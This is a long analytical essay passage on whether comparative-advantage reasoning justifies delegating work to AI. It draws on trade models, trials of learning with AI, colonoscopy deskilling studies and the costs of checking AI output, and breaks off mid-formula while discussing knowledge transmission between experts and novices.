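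*Dynamic Comparative Advantage and the Welfare Effects of Trade* (Redding, 1996) gives the example of South Korean steel. In the 1960s, a World Bank study concluded that a large steel mill there would be premature and uneconomic because the country lacked the raw materials and had a small home market. The government founded a steel company anyway in 1973, with an initial investment of $3.6 billion. By 1985, South Korea was making steel for less than Japan and for about two-thirds of the US cost.

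Oren Cass, of the think tank American Compass, asks what would happen if Australia bought all its technology from Israel and concentrated on herding kangaroos. He accepts that Australians would have more software and more kangaroo meat in the first year, but he doubts that the economy would develop well after that.

Redding defines a country as having a dynamic comparative advantage in a good if its opportunity cost of making that good is growing more slowly than the other country's. In his model, countries learn only by producing, so a country can have a dynamic comparative advantage in steel only while it makes steel.

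### How a division of work reinforces itself

Learning by doing means that a task costs less or is done better because people have done it before. Redding cites figures showing that, at 14 American shipyards building cargo ships during the Second World War, the labour needed per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time their total output doubled.

Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, gave an early mathematical account of how such learning affects trade. Countries get better at whatever they already make, so the initial pattern of trade becomes increasingly locked in. The same could happen to the person who can write 2 analyses or handle 4 meetings in an hour, and so gives up 2 meetings for each analysis. After a year of only meetings, she might handle 5 an hour but write only 1 analysis, so she would give up 5 meetings for each analysis.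 Anyone who measured her abilities then would conclude that she had been right to specialize in meetings, although much of the difference came from specializing.

Redding's model shows how specializing according to present ability can make a country poorer. Suppose two countries of equal size each spend half their income on textiles and half on electronics. The first country would get 1 percent better at making textiles each year if it put all its workers into them, and 6 percent better at making electronics if it put them all there instead. The second country would improve at electronics by only 2 percent a year, but it is ahead for now, and the first country's comparative advantage is in textiles.

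Learning in each industry is proportional to the number of workers there. Without trade, the first country has half its workers in each industry, so it improves by 0.5 percent a year in textiles and 3 percent in electronics, an average of 1.75 percent. With free trade, all its workers make textiles. It improves by 1 percent a year in textiles and not at all in electronics, but it can import 2 percent more electronics each year because its partner is learning. Its consumption therefore grows by an average of 1.5 percent a year, more slowly than without trade.

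In general, let s be the share of spending that goes on textiles. Let t and e be the yearly improvement if all the country's workers made textiles or electronics, and let e* be its partner's improvement in electronics. Trade slows the growth of consumption if

s·t + e* < (1 − s)·e.

In the example, the left side is 2.5 percent and the right side is 3 percent. Trade still makes the country richer at the start, as in Ricardo's theorem. If people discount future consumption at 5 percent a year, they are better off with trade only if that initial gain exceeds about 8 percent.

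Firms in Redding's model don't prevent the loss because what one firm's workers learn benefits every firm in the industry, so no firm has enough reason to pay for that learning. A subsidy for electronics could then make the country better off. It would need to last only until the country gained a comparative advantage in electronics, because its firms would then make electronics without help. If the country never gained that advantage, the subsidy couldn't be worthwhile. But Redding warns that a government would have to know how fast each industry in both countries would improve with and without the subsidy. Companies would also spend money lobbying for support.

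### Learning less and still gaining

In the model in *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade* (Young, 1991), a country eventually learns all it can from making any one good. It has mastered some of the goods it makes and is still learning to make more advanced ones, and what it learns from one advanced good helps it make others. Without trade, half of its workers make goods it is still learning to make.

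When a less advanced country trades with a more advanced one, they compete most directly over the less advanced country's most sophisticated goods. Its workers switch from making those goods to making ones they have already mastered. It then learns no faster than it would have without trade, and in some cases it stops learning. The more advanced country learns at least as fast as before. If the two have equal populations, even a tiny initial lead, perhaps from a temporary subsidy, grows without limit.

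Yet people in the less advanced country may still be better off, because their partner's progress makes imports cheaper. Young shows that they must be better off if the partner is large enough, and describes the smaller country as "latching on to a gigantic engine of technical progress". Trade can make them worse off if their country has more than twice its partner's population and cannot overtake it, and if they give enough weight to the future.

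A junior analyst who gives AI everything it does better may likewise be left with work she has already mastered. But AI is more like Young's large partner than his small one, so she may soon be able to buy far better analyses than she would ever have learned to write. She gains only if AI's progress brings her lower prices or better analyses, and if she still has something to sell.

### Evidence from 146 countries

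Atkin, Costinot and Fukui (2025), in *Globalization and the Ladder of Development*, estimated how much learning countries lose through trade. They used export records for 715 manufactured products from 146 countries between 1962 and 2014, and assumed that more capable countries are more likely to export complex products. They first counted a product as complex if the G-10 group of rich countries exported it unusually often. They used these ratings to score every country's capability, used the scores to rate the products again, and repeated this until the ratings and scores stabilized. Medicines, chemicals and cars were rated among the most complex products, and men's underwear, wood panels and plastic ornaments among the least.

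Making complex products might make a country more capable, but good schools or good government could also lead to both complex products and greater capability. Atkin and colleagues therefore needed something that changed what a country made without otherwise affecting its capability, and they used other countries' entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor. When China joined in 2001, its exports competed with the more complex of the products that Ghana and Bangladesh made, which tended to push those countries towards simpler ones. In Italy, South Korea and Thailand, Chinese exports competed with the simpler products and tended to push those countries towards more complex ones.

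Making more complex products raised a country's capability five years later, as well as its income per person. The effect on capability was about as strong in poor countries as in rich ones, and it held when Atkin and colleagues left out countries that had themselves joined the WTO during the period.

Whether trade as a whole speeds up learning depends on where foreign competition is toughest. Atkin and colleagues found that it is toughest for complex products, because more countries export them than simple ones. Trade therefore tends to push workers out of the industries where they learn most. If competition were toughest for simple products, trade would push every country towards complex ones and all of them could learn faster, which is what people who talk about a ladder of development usually have in mind.

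They then simulated how each country would have developed if it had stopped trading in 1962, and found that almost every country would have become more capable. For the 120 countries with enough data, they also estimated how the lost learning had affected consumption by 2012. It had reduced consumption or left it unchanged in 96.7 percent of them. The average loss was 8.4 percent of consumption, but the median was about 2.5 percent. The ordinary gains from trade were larger than the loss in all but a few countries.

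Premise 3 is therefore false for countries, because specializing according to present ability does change what they can do later. But most countries were still better off trading, so advocates of delegation could accept that people lose some skill and still be right. Critics can point out that the poorest countries tended to lose most, which suggests that delegation is riskier for beginners than for experts. They can add that the comparison is with no trade. In the same model, a government can do better than leaving the market alone by subsidizing jobs in complex industries, whether or not the country trades. For a person, the equivalent would be to keep delegating but practise more than today's prices would justify.

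The size of the loss is uncertain because nobody has observed these countries without trade. When Atkin and colleagues instead defined complex products as those that few countries make, the median loss fell to 0.2 percent. When they allowed for trade in parts and materials, the median rose to 3 percent and the average to 12.5 percent.

They studied manufacturing, and the direction of the effect could be different for AI. People may learn faster than before if AI takes over formatting and data entry and leaves them the hard parts of an analysis, but more slowly if AI takes over the hard parts. Masley and Johannes had much the same disagreement about how much people learn from drudgery.

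### Protecting an infant skill

Governments have long used the possibility of learning to justify tariffs and subsidies for "infant" industries, which are too new to compete with established foreign firms. In 1848, the economist John Stuart Mill accepted that a temporary tariff could help a country establish an industry. Under what economists call the Mill test, the industry must eventually be able to survive without protection. Charles Bastable, an Irish economist, later added that the eventual benefits must be greater than the cost of protecting the industry.

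Both tests can apply to a skill. Suppose a consultant needs 100 analyses this year. She can earn $40 an hour in meetings and takes half an hour to write an analysis, so each one costs her $20 in lost earnings, while using AI would cost $10. Writing them all herself would cost $1,000 more than using AI, but with that practice she could write 5 an hour next year, at a cost of $8 each. The table shows how much she would save next year, discounted at 10 percent, for different numbers of analyses and AI prices that year.

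| Analyses needed next year | AI's price next year | Her saving, discounted | Mill's test | Bastable's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | $182 | Passes | Fails |
| 1,000 | $10 | $1,818 | Passes | Passes |
| 1,000 | $5 | None | Fails | Fails |

In the first row, she ends up cheaper than AI but never recovers the $1,000. In the last row, AI's price has fallen too, so she is still more expensive despite her practice. A person who competes with AI cannot count on catching up, because AI is improving too. By contrast, people who defend infant industries often assume that established firms are ahead only because they started first, which is how Ludwig von Mises describes their argument in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Mises contra Kealey*.

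But writing analyses may be worth practising even if she will never again write one for money. Suppose the practice makes her better in meetings, so she can earn $44 an hour there next year. Over 500 hours, the increase is worth $2,000, or $1,818 after discounting, which more than repays the $1,000 even if AI charges $5. This skill would fail Mill's test, which is only about whether she can eventually compete at the task itself. The practice could repay her in the same way if it enabled her to check AI's analyses.

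A common objection to protecting a new industry, made in the Mises Institute's *The Rothbard Reader*, is that private investors would cover its early losses if its prospects were good enough. The consultant has even more reason to pay for learning than a firm does in Redding's model, because she keeps much of what she learns. If she expects to need 1,000 analyses next year at $10 each, she will see that spending $1,000 on practice now is worthwhile. She doesn't need a rule against AI, and she can still follow the theorem as long as she counts future skill as part of what she produces.

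This answer fails if she misjudges what she will lose. Suppose she wrongly believes that practice would get her to only 3 analyses an hour. She would then expect each one to cost her $13.33 next year, so she would delegate and never discover the mistake. The loss is also easy to overlook, because each analysis she gives to AI barely affects her skill and she doesn't see the decline while AI does the work. People can also make the opposite mistake and keep practising a skill because they are proud of it or spent years learning it.

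She will also practise too little if some of the benefits go to others, such as colleagues who would have learned from her.

Competition can cause the same problem even if everyone judges correctly. Suppose two trainees want the same promotion, which will go to whoever finishes more work this year. If both practise, each has an even chance and both become more skilled. But whoever delegates to AI will finish more, so both delegate. Each still has an even chance, but neither has learned much. A trainee who works for herself may not have $1,000 to spare, and she can't raise it from investors as a steel mill could, because they can't buy shares in her skill.

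### Moving the freed time to a second skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model people who do not look ahead at all. H is a person's ability, from 0 to 1, D is the share of tasks the person delegates, and K is the AI's ability. K stays fixed, while H and D change over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, ability grows through learning and shrinks through forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D, and learn slowly if they have little ability to build on. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets someone with no ability begin to learn. People forget in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate (D̄ is the average). The other Greek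 letters set the speed of each process.

Park and colleagues ran simulations with 100 people and some random variation. Average ability stayed above 0.8 as long as K was below 0.8, but fell to 0.16 when K was 0.9. With K at 0.9, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average ability to 0.31.

Park and colleagues then gave people two skills and a limited amount of time. If people delegated the first skill and did nothing with the time they saved, they lost that skill and kept the other. If they put all the saved time into the second skill, their average ability across the two rose slightly. But if AI was good at both, people lost both, wherever they put their time. Moving to a second skill therefore helped only while AI was still weak at it. They conclude that comparative advantage delays the loss of ability but doesn't prevent it.

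This conclusion follows from the paper's choice of equations. If people delegate everything, D is 1, the learning term disappears and ability falls towards zero, however well they once knew the task. People in the model also delegate more whenever AI is better than they are, which is a rule of absolute advantage. A person who followed comparative advantage would keep the task where AI's lead was smallest and go on practising it. The paper does not give the equations for two skills, but if people delegate by the same rule there, they lose both because they ignore comparative advantage. The model also leaves out what people gain from AI's work. As in Young's model, they could become less able and still be better off.

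Park and colleagues also say the loss is practically irreversible. They estimate that someone who had lost all ability and then stopped using AI would need about 2,000 units of time to recover half of it. But in their equation, people relearn faster as their ability returns, so at their learning rate of 0.05 the recovery takes only about 92 units. At their forgetting rate of 0.03, the fall in ability from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation also takes about 92 units.

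The researchers tested the model against 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The scores came from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They measured delegation by the share of people using the internet. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in scores.

This is weak evidence about AI. The scores end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and using the internet differs from letting a machine do one's mathematics. Changes in teaching and the pandemic may also have lowered scores, and Park and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish the cause. They fitted only the equation for learning and forgetting, so they didn't test how people decide to delegate or what happens when people have a second skill. They describe the sudden collapse at high K as a hypothesis. To measure how fast people learn and forget,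 they propose randomized trials that vary access to AI and track participants' skills.

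## Unaided skill and the ability to check AI work

Researchers have already run several trials like those Park and colleagues propose, in which some people get AI, others don't, and everyone then works without it. These trials test the third premise of the argument for delegation, that people's abilities don't depend on who does the work. They also bear on the fourth, that people can tell good output from bad.

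The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for an expert who stops practising and gets worse, and "never-skilling" for a novice who never becomes good. The expert can compare AI's work with what she used to do herself, but the novice has no such standard and may not realize that anything is missing.

### Skills that people never acquire

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The trial ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, pupils practised problems on material they had already covered, then took an exam without help. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used a version that the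 researchers had set up, with advice from teachers, to protect learning. The rest had only their notes and textbook.

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the group without AI in practice, but 17 percent lower on the exam. Pupils with the tutoring version scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same on the exam. The tutoring version therefore prevented the harm but did not improve their unaided performance. The first version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports that pupils often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, and did not think they had learned less. The main weakness is that the exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what pupils took away from one session. A year of such sessions could have a larger or smaller effect.

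Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

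Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
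| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who were keener to learn might have scored higher anyway. Shen and Tamkin also encouraged delegation by paying a flat fee and telling everyone to finish as fast as possible. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although The Next Web calls them mostly junior. Even experienced people can fail to acquire a skill that is new to them.

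Other trials found no harm, or a benefit. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who could generate code with AI wrote programs that were 1.8 times as correct as those of a group without it. When both groups later worked without AI, they did equally well, and a week later the AI group was ahead by a small, statistically insignificant margin. The AI group may have kept up because the training included tasks in which everyone changed code by hand. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between the two groups given hints was not significant.

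A chess computer takes the opponent's place, so, like a hint, it leaves the learner to solve the problem. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. When the lawyers later worked without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their work was more often either good or poor, apparently because some had learned from the AI while others had relied on it instead of learning.

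Yao's own study covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Yao couldn't see who used AI and inferred it from three habits: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and resubmitting less often within half an hour of a failure. Most users had never reached the finals of two international contests that keep AI out. Among these non-finalists, users whose habits were one standard deviation closer to this pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT came out, a difference equal to 6 percent of the average gain. Among finalists, the pattern made no significant difference. For finalists who had started competing since AI coding tools arrived, a larger shift towards the pattern went with higher team scores in one of the contests, but this result comes from 67 people and narrowly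 misses the usual threshold for significance.

Yao suggests that people who practise with AI get through qualifying rounds without AI, while those who let it do their practice for them don't. But AI may not explain these habits. Users didn't change them abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and newer users differed most from older ones on hard problems, where AI was least likely to help. Finalists who fitted the pattern also gained less when Yao included less active users.

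Most of these experiments used AI systems that are now years old. Better systems might teach better, but they also make it easier to skip the work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, because users don't have to think about what to ask.

### Skills that people lose

There is less evidence that AI makes people lose skills they already have, and much of it comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies only one direct study of deskilling, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three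 months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but nobody assigned patients to AI at random. If doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, for example, they would have found fewer adenomas in the other patients even if their own skill had not changed.

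*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

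| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

This null result has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. That group's last phase also came about 17 months after its first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The result for experienced doctors is more informative. Their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the corresponding figure for adenomas was 0.69. A lasting loss that large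 therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, and suggest that the effect may wear off once AI is gone. If so, the doctors still knew how to find adenomas but may have been looking less carefully because they had got used to having help. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI arrived. Yao mentions a similar finding from a call centre, where staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it.

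*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that early studies do not establish a decline in unaided skill that persists after people stop using AI. Such a decline would be hard to detect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but are small, and that records of AI use, though they cover many people, don't show what those people can do without it.

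Premise 3 is therefore false for people who are still learning, at least when AI does the part of the work that would have taught them. For established skills, the evidence is mixed and covers short periods. The evidence is also mixed on advocates' possible reply that people take the loss into account when they choose to delegate. The Turkish pupils did not, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. The programmers were more realistic, since self-reported learning was higher among those who worked without AI.

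### Judging work without doing it

In Ricardo's example, English drinkers can taste the Portuguese wine and buy elsewhere if it is bad, but a client who buys an analysis may never find out that it was wrong. Economists call such products credence goods because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after using them. Judging an analysis can also take much of the ability needed to write one. For instance, a reader who doesn't know an industry won't notice that a report on it leaves out the main competitor.

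Checking therefore adds to the time that delegated work takes. The person who can write 2 analyses or handle 4 meetings an hour needs 30 minutes to write an analysis. If AI writes one in exchange for her handling a meeting, she spends only 15 minutes. But if a proper check takes more than another 15 minutes, she would do better to write the analysis herself, even though AI has the comparative advantage in analyses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI agents, makes the same point about high-stakes work, where the cost of monitoring AI may make a human the cheaper choice.

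She could also skip the check and accept some errors. Let v be the time a check takes, q the share of AI analyses that are wrong, and d the chance that she catches an error when she checks. Let L be the time she loses if an error goes unnoticed, and r the time it takes to rewrite a faulty analysis. Checking is worthwhile if

v < q·d·(L − r).

Suppose a check takes 6 minutes, a rewrite takes 30, and she loses 5 hours to each unnoticed error. Suppose also that she makes no such errors in her own work and never rejects a sound analysis. The table shows her best choice and the total time each AI analysis then takes her, counting its price as 15 minutes.

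| AI's error rate | Her chance of catching an error | Should she check? | Average cost per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | Yes | 25.2 minutes |
| 5% | 40% | No | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 80% or 40% | No | 18 minutes |

In the first row, delegating saves her nearly 5 minutes on each analysis. If she then loses half her ability to catch errors, checking is no longer worth the time and the saving disappears. In the last row, AI is so reliable that she gains most by not checking, and her ability doesn't matter. Better AI can therefore make up for lost skill, provided she knows that the error rate has fallen to 1 percent. To know that, she or somebody else has to check a sample.

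Her skill matters more when mistakes are serious. If an unnoticed error wastes 50 hours, she should check every analysis even at an error rate of 1 percent. If she has an 80 percent chance of catching an error, each AI analysis takes about 27 minutes of her time on average, so delegating still saves time. If she has a 40 percent chance, it takes about 39 minutes, and she should write the analysis herself. In such cases, only people who can check well gain from delegating.

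Some work is far easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 is correct. Software can likewise confirm every step of a proof written for a computer to check, but the buyer still has to understand what the theorem states, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem is no use. Programs with tests are harder to check. The tests run quickly and need no skill from the buyer, but they cover only the situations somebody thought of. Tomašev and colleagues put formal proofs at one end of a scale of verifiability and open-ended research, which needs "expensive, labor-intensive oversight", at the other.

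A buyer has to wait for the outcome to check a forecast, and one outcome is little evidence of whether it was sound. If an AI system gives an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound. A conventional statistical test would need about 180 such forecasts to tell whether the events happen 70 percent of the time or only 60 percent. But anyone can count how often the events happen, so a buyer who can't judge a single forecast can still judge a forecaster with a long record.

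Diagnosis is difficult to check because some errors go unnoticed. A laboratory examines the polyps that a doctor removes, so false alarms are discovered. If the doctor misses a polyp, nobody knows unless it causes trouble years later. To check for missed polyps, someone equally skilled would have to look again. Strategic advice is even harder to check, because a company that follows it never sees what would have happened otherwise and is unlikely to face the same decision often enough to build a record.

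Even skilled people don't always catch AI's errors. Yao cites an experiment in which both experienced and novice radiologists made more wrong diagnoses when AI gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. In another, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percent less likely than those without it to solve a problem that was beyond the system's abilities.

People can check some things they could not have made, as film critics do, but doing a task may be one of the main ways to learn what goes wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz around the skills needed to supervise AI, so it covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code. The AI group fell furthest behind on debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

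Buyers who can't check AI work themselves can sometimes rely on others to do it. Tomašev and colleagues describe markets in which an AI agent puts down a deposit and loses it if a panel of human experts or other AI systems rejects its work. Someone must still be able to check the work, even if most buyers can't. A panel of AI systems could do this alone only if it didn't share the seller's mistakes, and it may share them if the panel and the seller run on the same few models.

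As AI does more of the work, people may spend more of their time checking it. If good checkers become scarce as a result, the theorem would imply that more people should move into checking, so more people would need the skill to do it.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this division of work in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial processes. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But people learn to handle emergencies partly by doing the routine work. As the automation improves, they get less practice and have to step in only when the situation is unusually difficult.

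Routine work produces both output and the skill to deal with exceptions. Suppose an accountant has a comparative advantage in spotting suspicious transactions and AI has one in ordinary bookkeeping. The theorem implies that each should specialize in that task. But if the accountant can spot suspicious transactions only because she has entered thousands of ordinary ones, handing the bookkeeping to AI will gradually weaken the skill that justified dividing the work this way.

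Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which companies commonly propose to keep safe by having a person approve what they do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. The person has her own work to finish and must also follow the agent's plans, the tools it uses and the text it produces, which appears faster than she can read it. After many requests for approval, she stops paying close attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

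Their argument combines a loss of attention with a loss of skill. The evidence for lost attention is more convincing, since people have long found it hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly everything correctly. The claim that long use of AI erodes skill relies partly on studies that cannot establish a lasting loss, and the case of the Norwegian doctors is some evidence against it. The remedies also differ, because an overseer who has lost her skill needs practice, while one who approves everything because the requests never stop needs fewer of them.

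Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction, meaning points where the user has to stop and think. They also want employers to rotate overseers and help them keep up their skills. Tomašev and colleagues also favour friction, but warn that overseers who face too many requests will start approving them by habit. Tomašev and colleagues would let routine work run without interruption and ask for a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. That requires the system to detect when its uncertainty is high, and they note that current AI models tend to be overconfident.

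### Giving people work that AI does more cheaply

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a system for assigning tasks should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people some work that it would otherwise give to AI. Without this practice, they fear, people will still be able to delegate work but not to judge the results. In aviation, according to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly advised pilots to use autopilot as little as possible so that they could fly when it failed.

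The assignment is inefficient only if today's output is all that counts. Suppose the person in the example needs 100 analyses a month, AI gets 5 percent of them wrong, and each unnoticed error loses her 5 hours. If she delegates them all and her chance of catching errors falls to 40 percent, the analyses take 3,000 minutes of her time in total. If writing 10 of them herself keeps that chance at 80 percent, the total is 2,568 minutes, a saving of more than 7 hours a month. But if AI gets only 1 percent wrong, she shouldn't be checking its work at all. Writing 10 analyses herself would then waste 2 hours a month, unless the practice had some other use.

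The proposal is therefore most useful where AI makes a fair number of errors or where its errors are serious, and where people can catch them only if they keep practising. Nobody knows how much practice that takes. The 10 analyses in the example are an assumption, and none of the experiments described here compared people who practised different amounts.

Practising without AI can also harm other people. If the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done so during the second phase, they might have missed polyps in several of every 100 patients. Experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would have lost nothing. Unaided practice is least harmful where AI adds least, but the people who most need to learn are often those whom AI helps most. Doctors could protect patients by examining them unaided first and then looking again with AI. This takes longer,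 but it also reduces people's tendency to agree with AI when they see its answer before forming their own, a bias that Mitchell and colleagues mention.

People may also skip unaided practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did so despite strict warnings. The participants were paid online workers, and employees who value their skills might be more likely to follow the rule. But an employee with a deadline has the same reason to use AI anyway. Employees can also have AI write the detailed justifications that Tomašev and colleagues want experts to provide.

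Regular tests without AI would give people a reason to practise honestly. Yao's finalists had all passed such tests, which may be why signs of AI use were not associated with slower progress among them. But Yao can't tell whether the prospect of a contest made people practise properly or the contests selected people who would have done so anyway. Employers would improve their staff's skills by testing them only in the first case.

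Tests would at least reveal a decline in unaided skill. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes measuring a person's performance without AI at two times and dividing the change by the time between them. The goal would then be to maximize the combined performance of the person and the AI while keeping this rate from falling below zero. Di Santi and Florida have tested the idea only in a computer simulation.

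The condition that AI use must not weaken unaided skill is too strict as a general rule, because even calculators would fail it if they weakened mental arithmetic at all. An employer could instead set a minimum score for the few skills its staff need to catch expensive errors, and assign extra practice only to people whose scores approach that minimum.

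## Training and shared knowledge as by-products of work

When an employer has its staff practise without AI, much of the benefit goes to other people. A junior lawyer who drafts contracts today may be advising another firm's clients in ten years. A programmer who works out an obscure fault and posts the answer online helps strangers who will never pay her. These benefits are externalities, and the guarantee that trade makes a whole economy better off assumes there are none. Everyone who delegates to AI can therefore be making the right choice for themselves while the group ends up worse off.

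The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that innovation and productivity growth were by-products of experience (Fortune, 2026). Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conclude in a paper that if enough entry-level jobs disappear, office employers will suffer too (reported in Fortune, 2026).

### A first job at the White House

The Harvard economist Jason Furman chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, from 2013 to early 2017. In October 2026 he told the news site Axios that if he were running the council now and had to choose between 20 staff and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected replies from other veterans of economic policy, who warned against relying on AI too much. Furman then wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026)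 that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 or so people did when he ran it.

Furman had started there in a junior role under President Clinton, tracking economic data, writing short memos and helping Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen with their speeches. He believes AI could do 95 percent of that job, with the rest being looking after Stiglitz on trips. But he says he would not be the person he is today without that experience and the mentorship of Stiglitz and Yellen.

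If Joseph Stiglitz had had today's AI at the Council of Economic Advisers, comparative advantage would have been a reason to assign the memos to it rather than to a junior like Jason Furman. The council would have lost little at the time, but Furman would have missed the training, and a later president who needed someone to chair the council would have lost out too. Neither could have paid Stiglitz to keep a junior.

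Juniors might still learn in other ways. Furman thinks that junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body that hires similar people, are safer from AI because they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. If Furman learned mainly from being around Stiglitz and Yellen, a junior who attended their meetings could learn much the same without writing the memos, although the memos were what made him worth hiring.

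### Who learns from whom

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models this kind of learning across a whole economy. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice does routine work for one expert and picks up that expert's tacit knowledge by working alongside them. In the next period, the novice is exactly as skilled as the expert was. Each working expert needs more than one novice, so the best experts have several successors and the worst have none.

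Imagine a profession with six novices and six experts, where the experts' skills are rated 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they work for. If each expert needs three novices, the two best experts hire all six. The next generation then has three people rated 100 and three rated 80, an average of 90. Now suppose AI takes over a third of the novices' work, so each expert needs only two. All six novices still have jobs, and output rises at once because three experts are working instead of two. But two of the novices now learn from the expert rated 60, so the next generation averages only 80.

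Ide shows that if each expert needs n novices, output in the long run grows each period by a factor of

n^θ,

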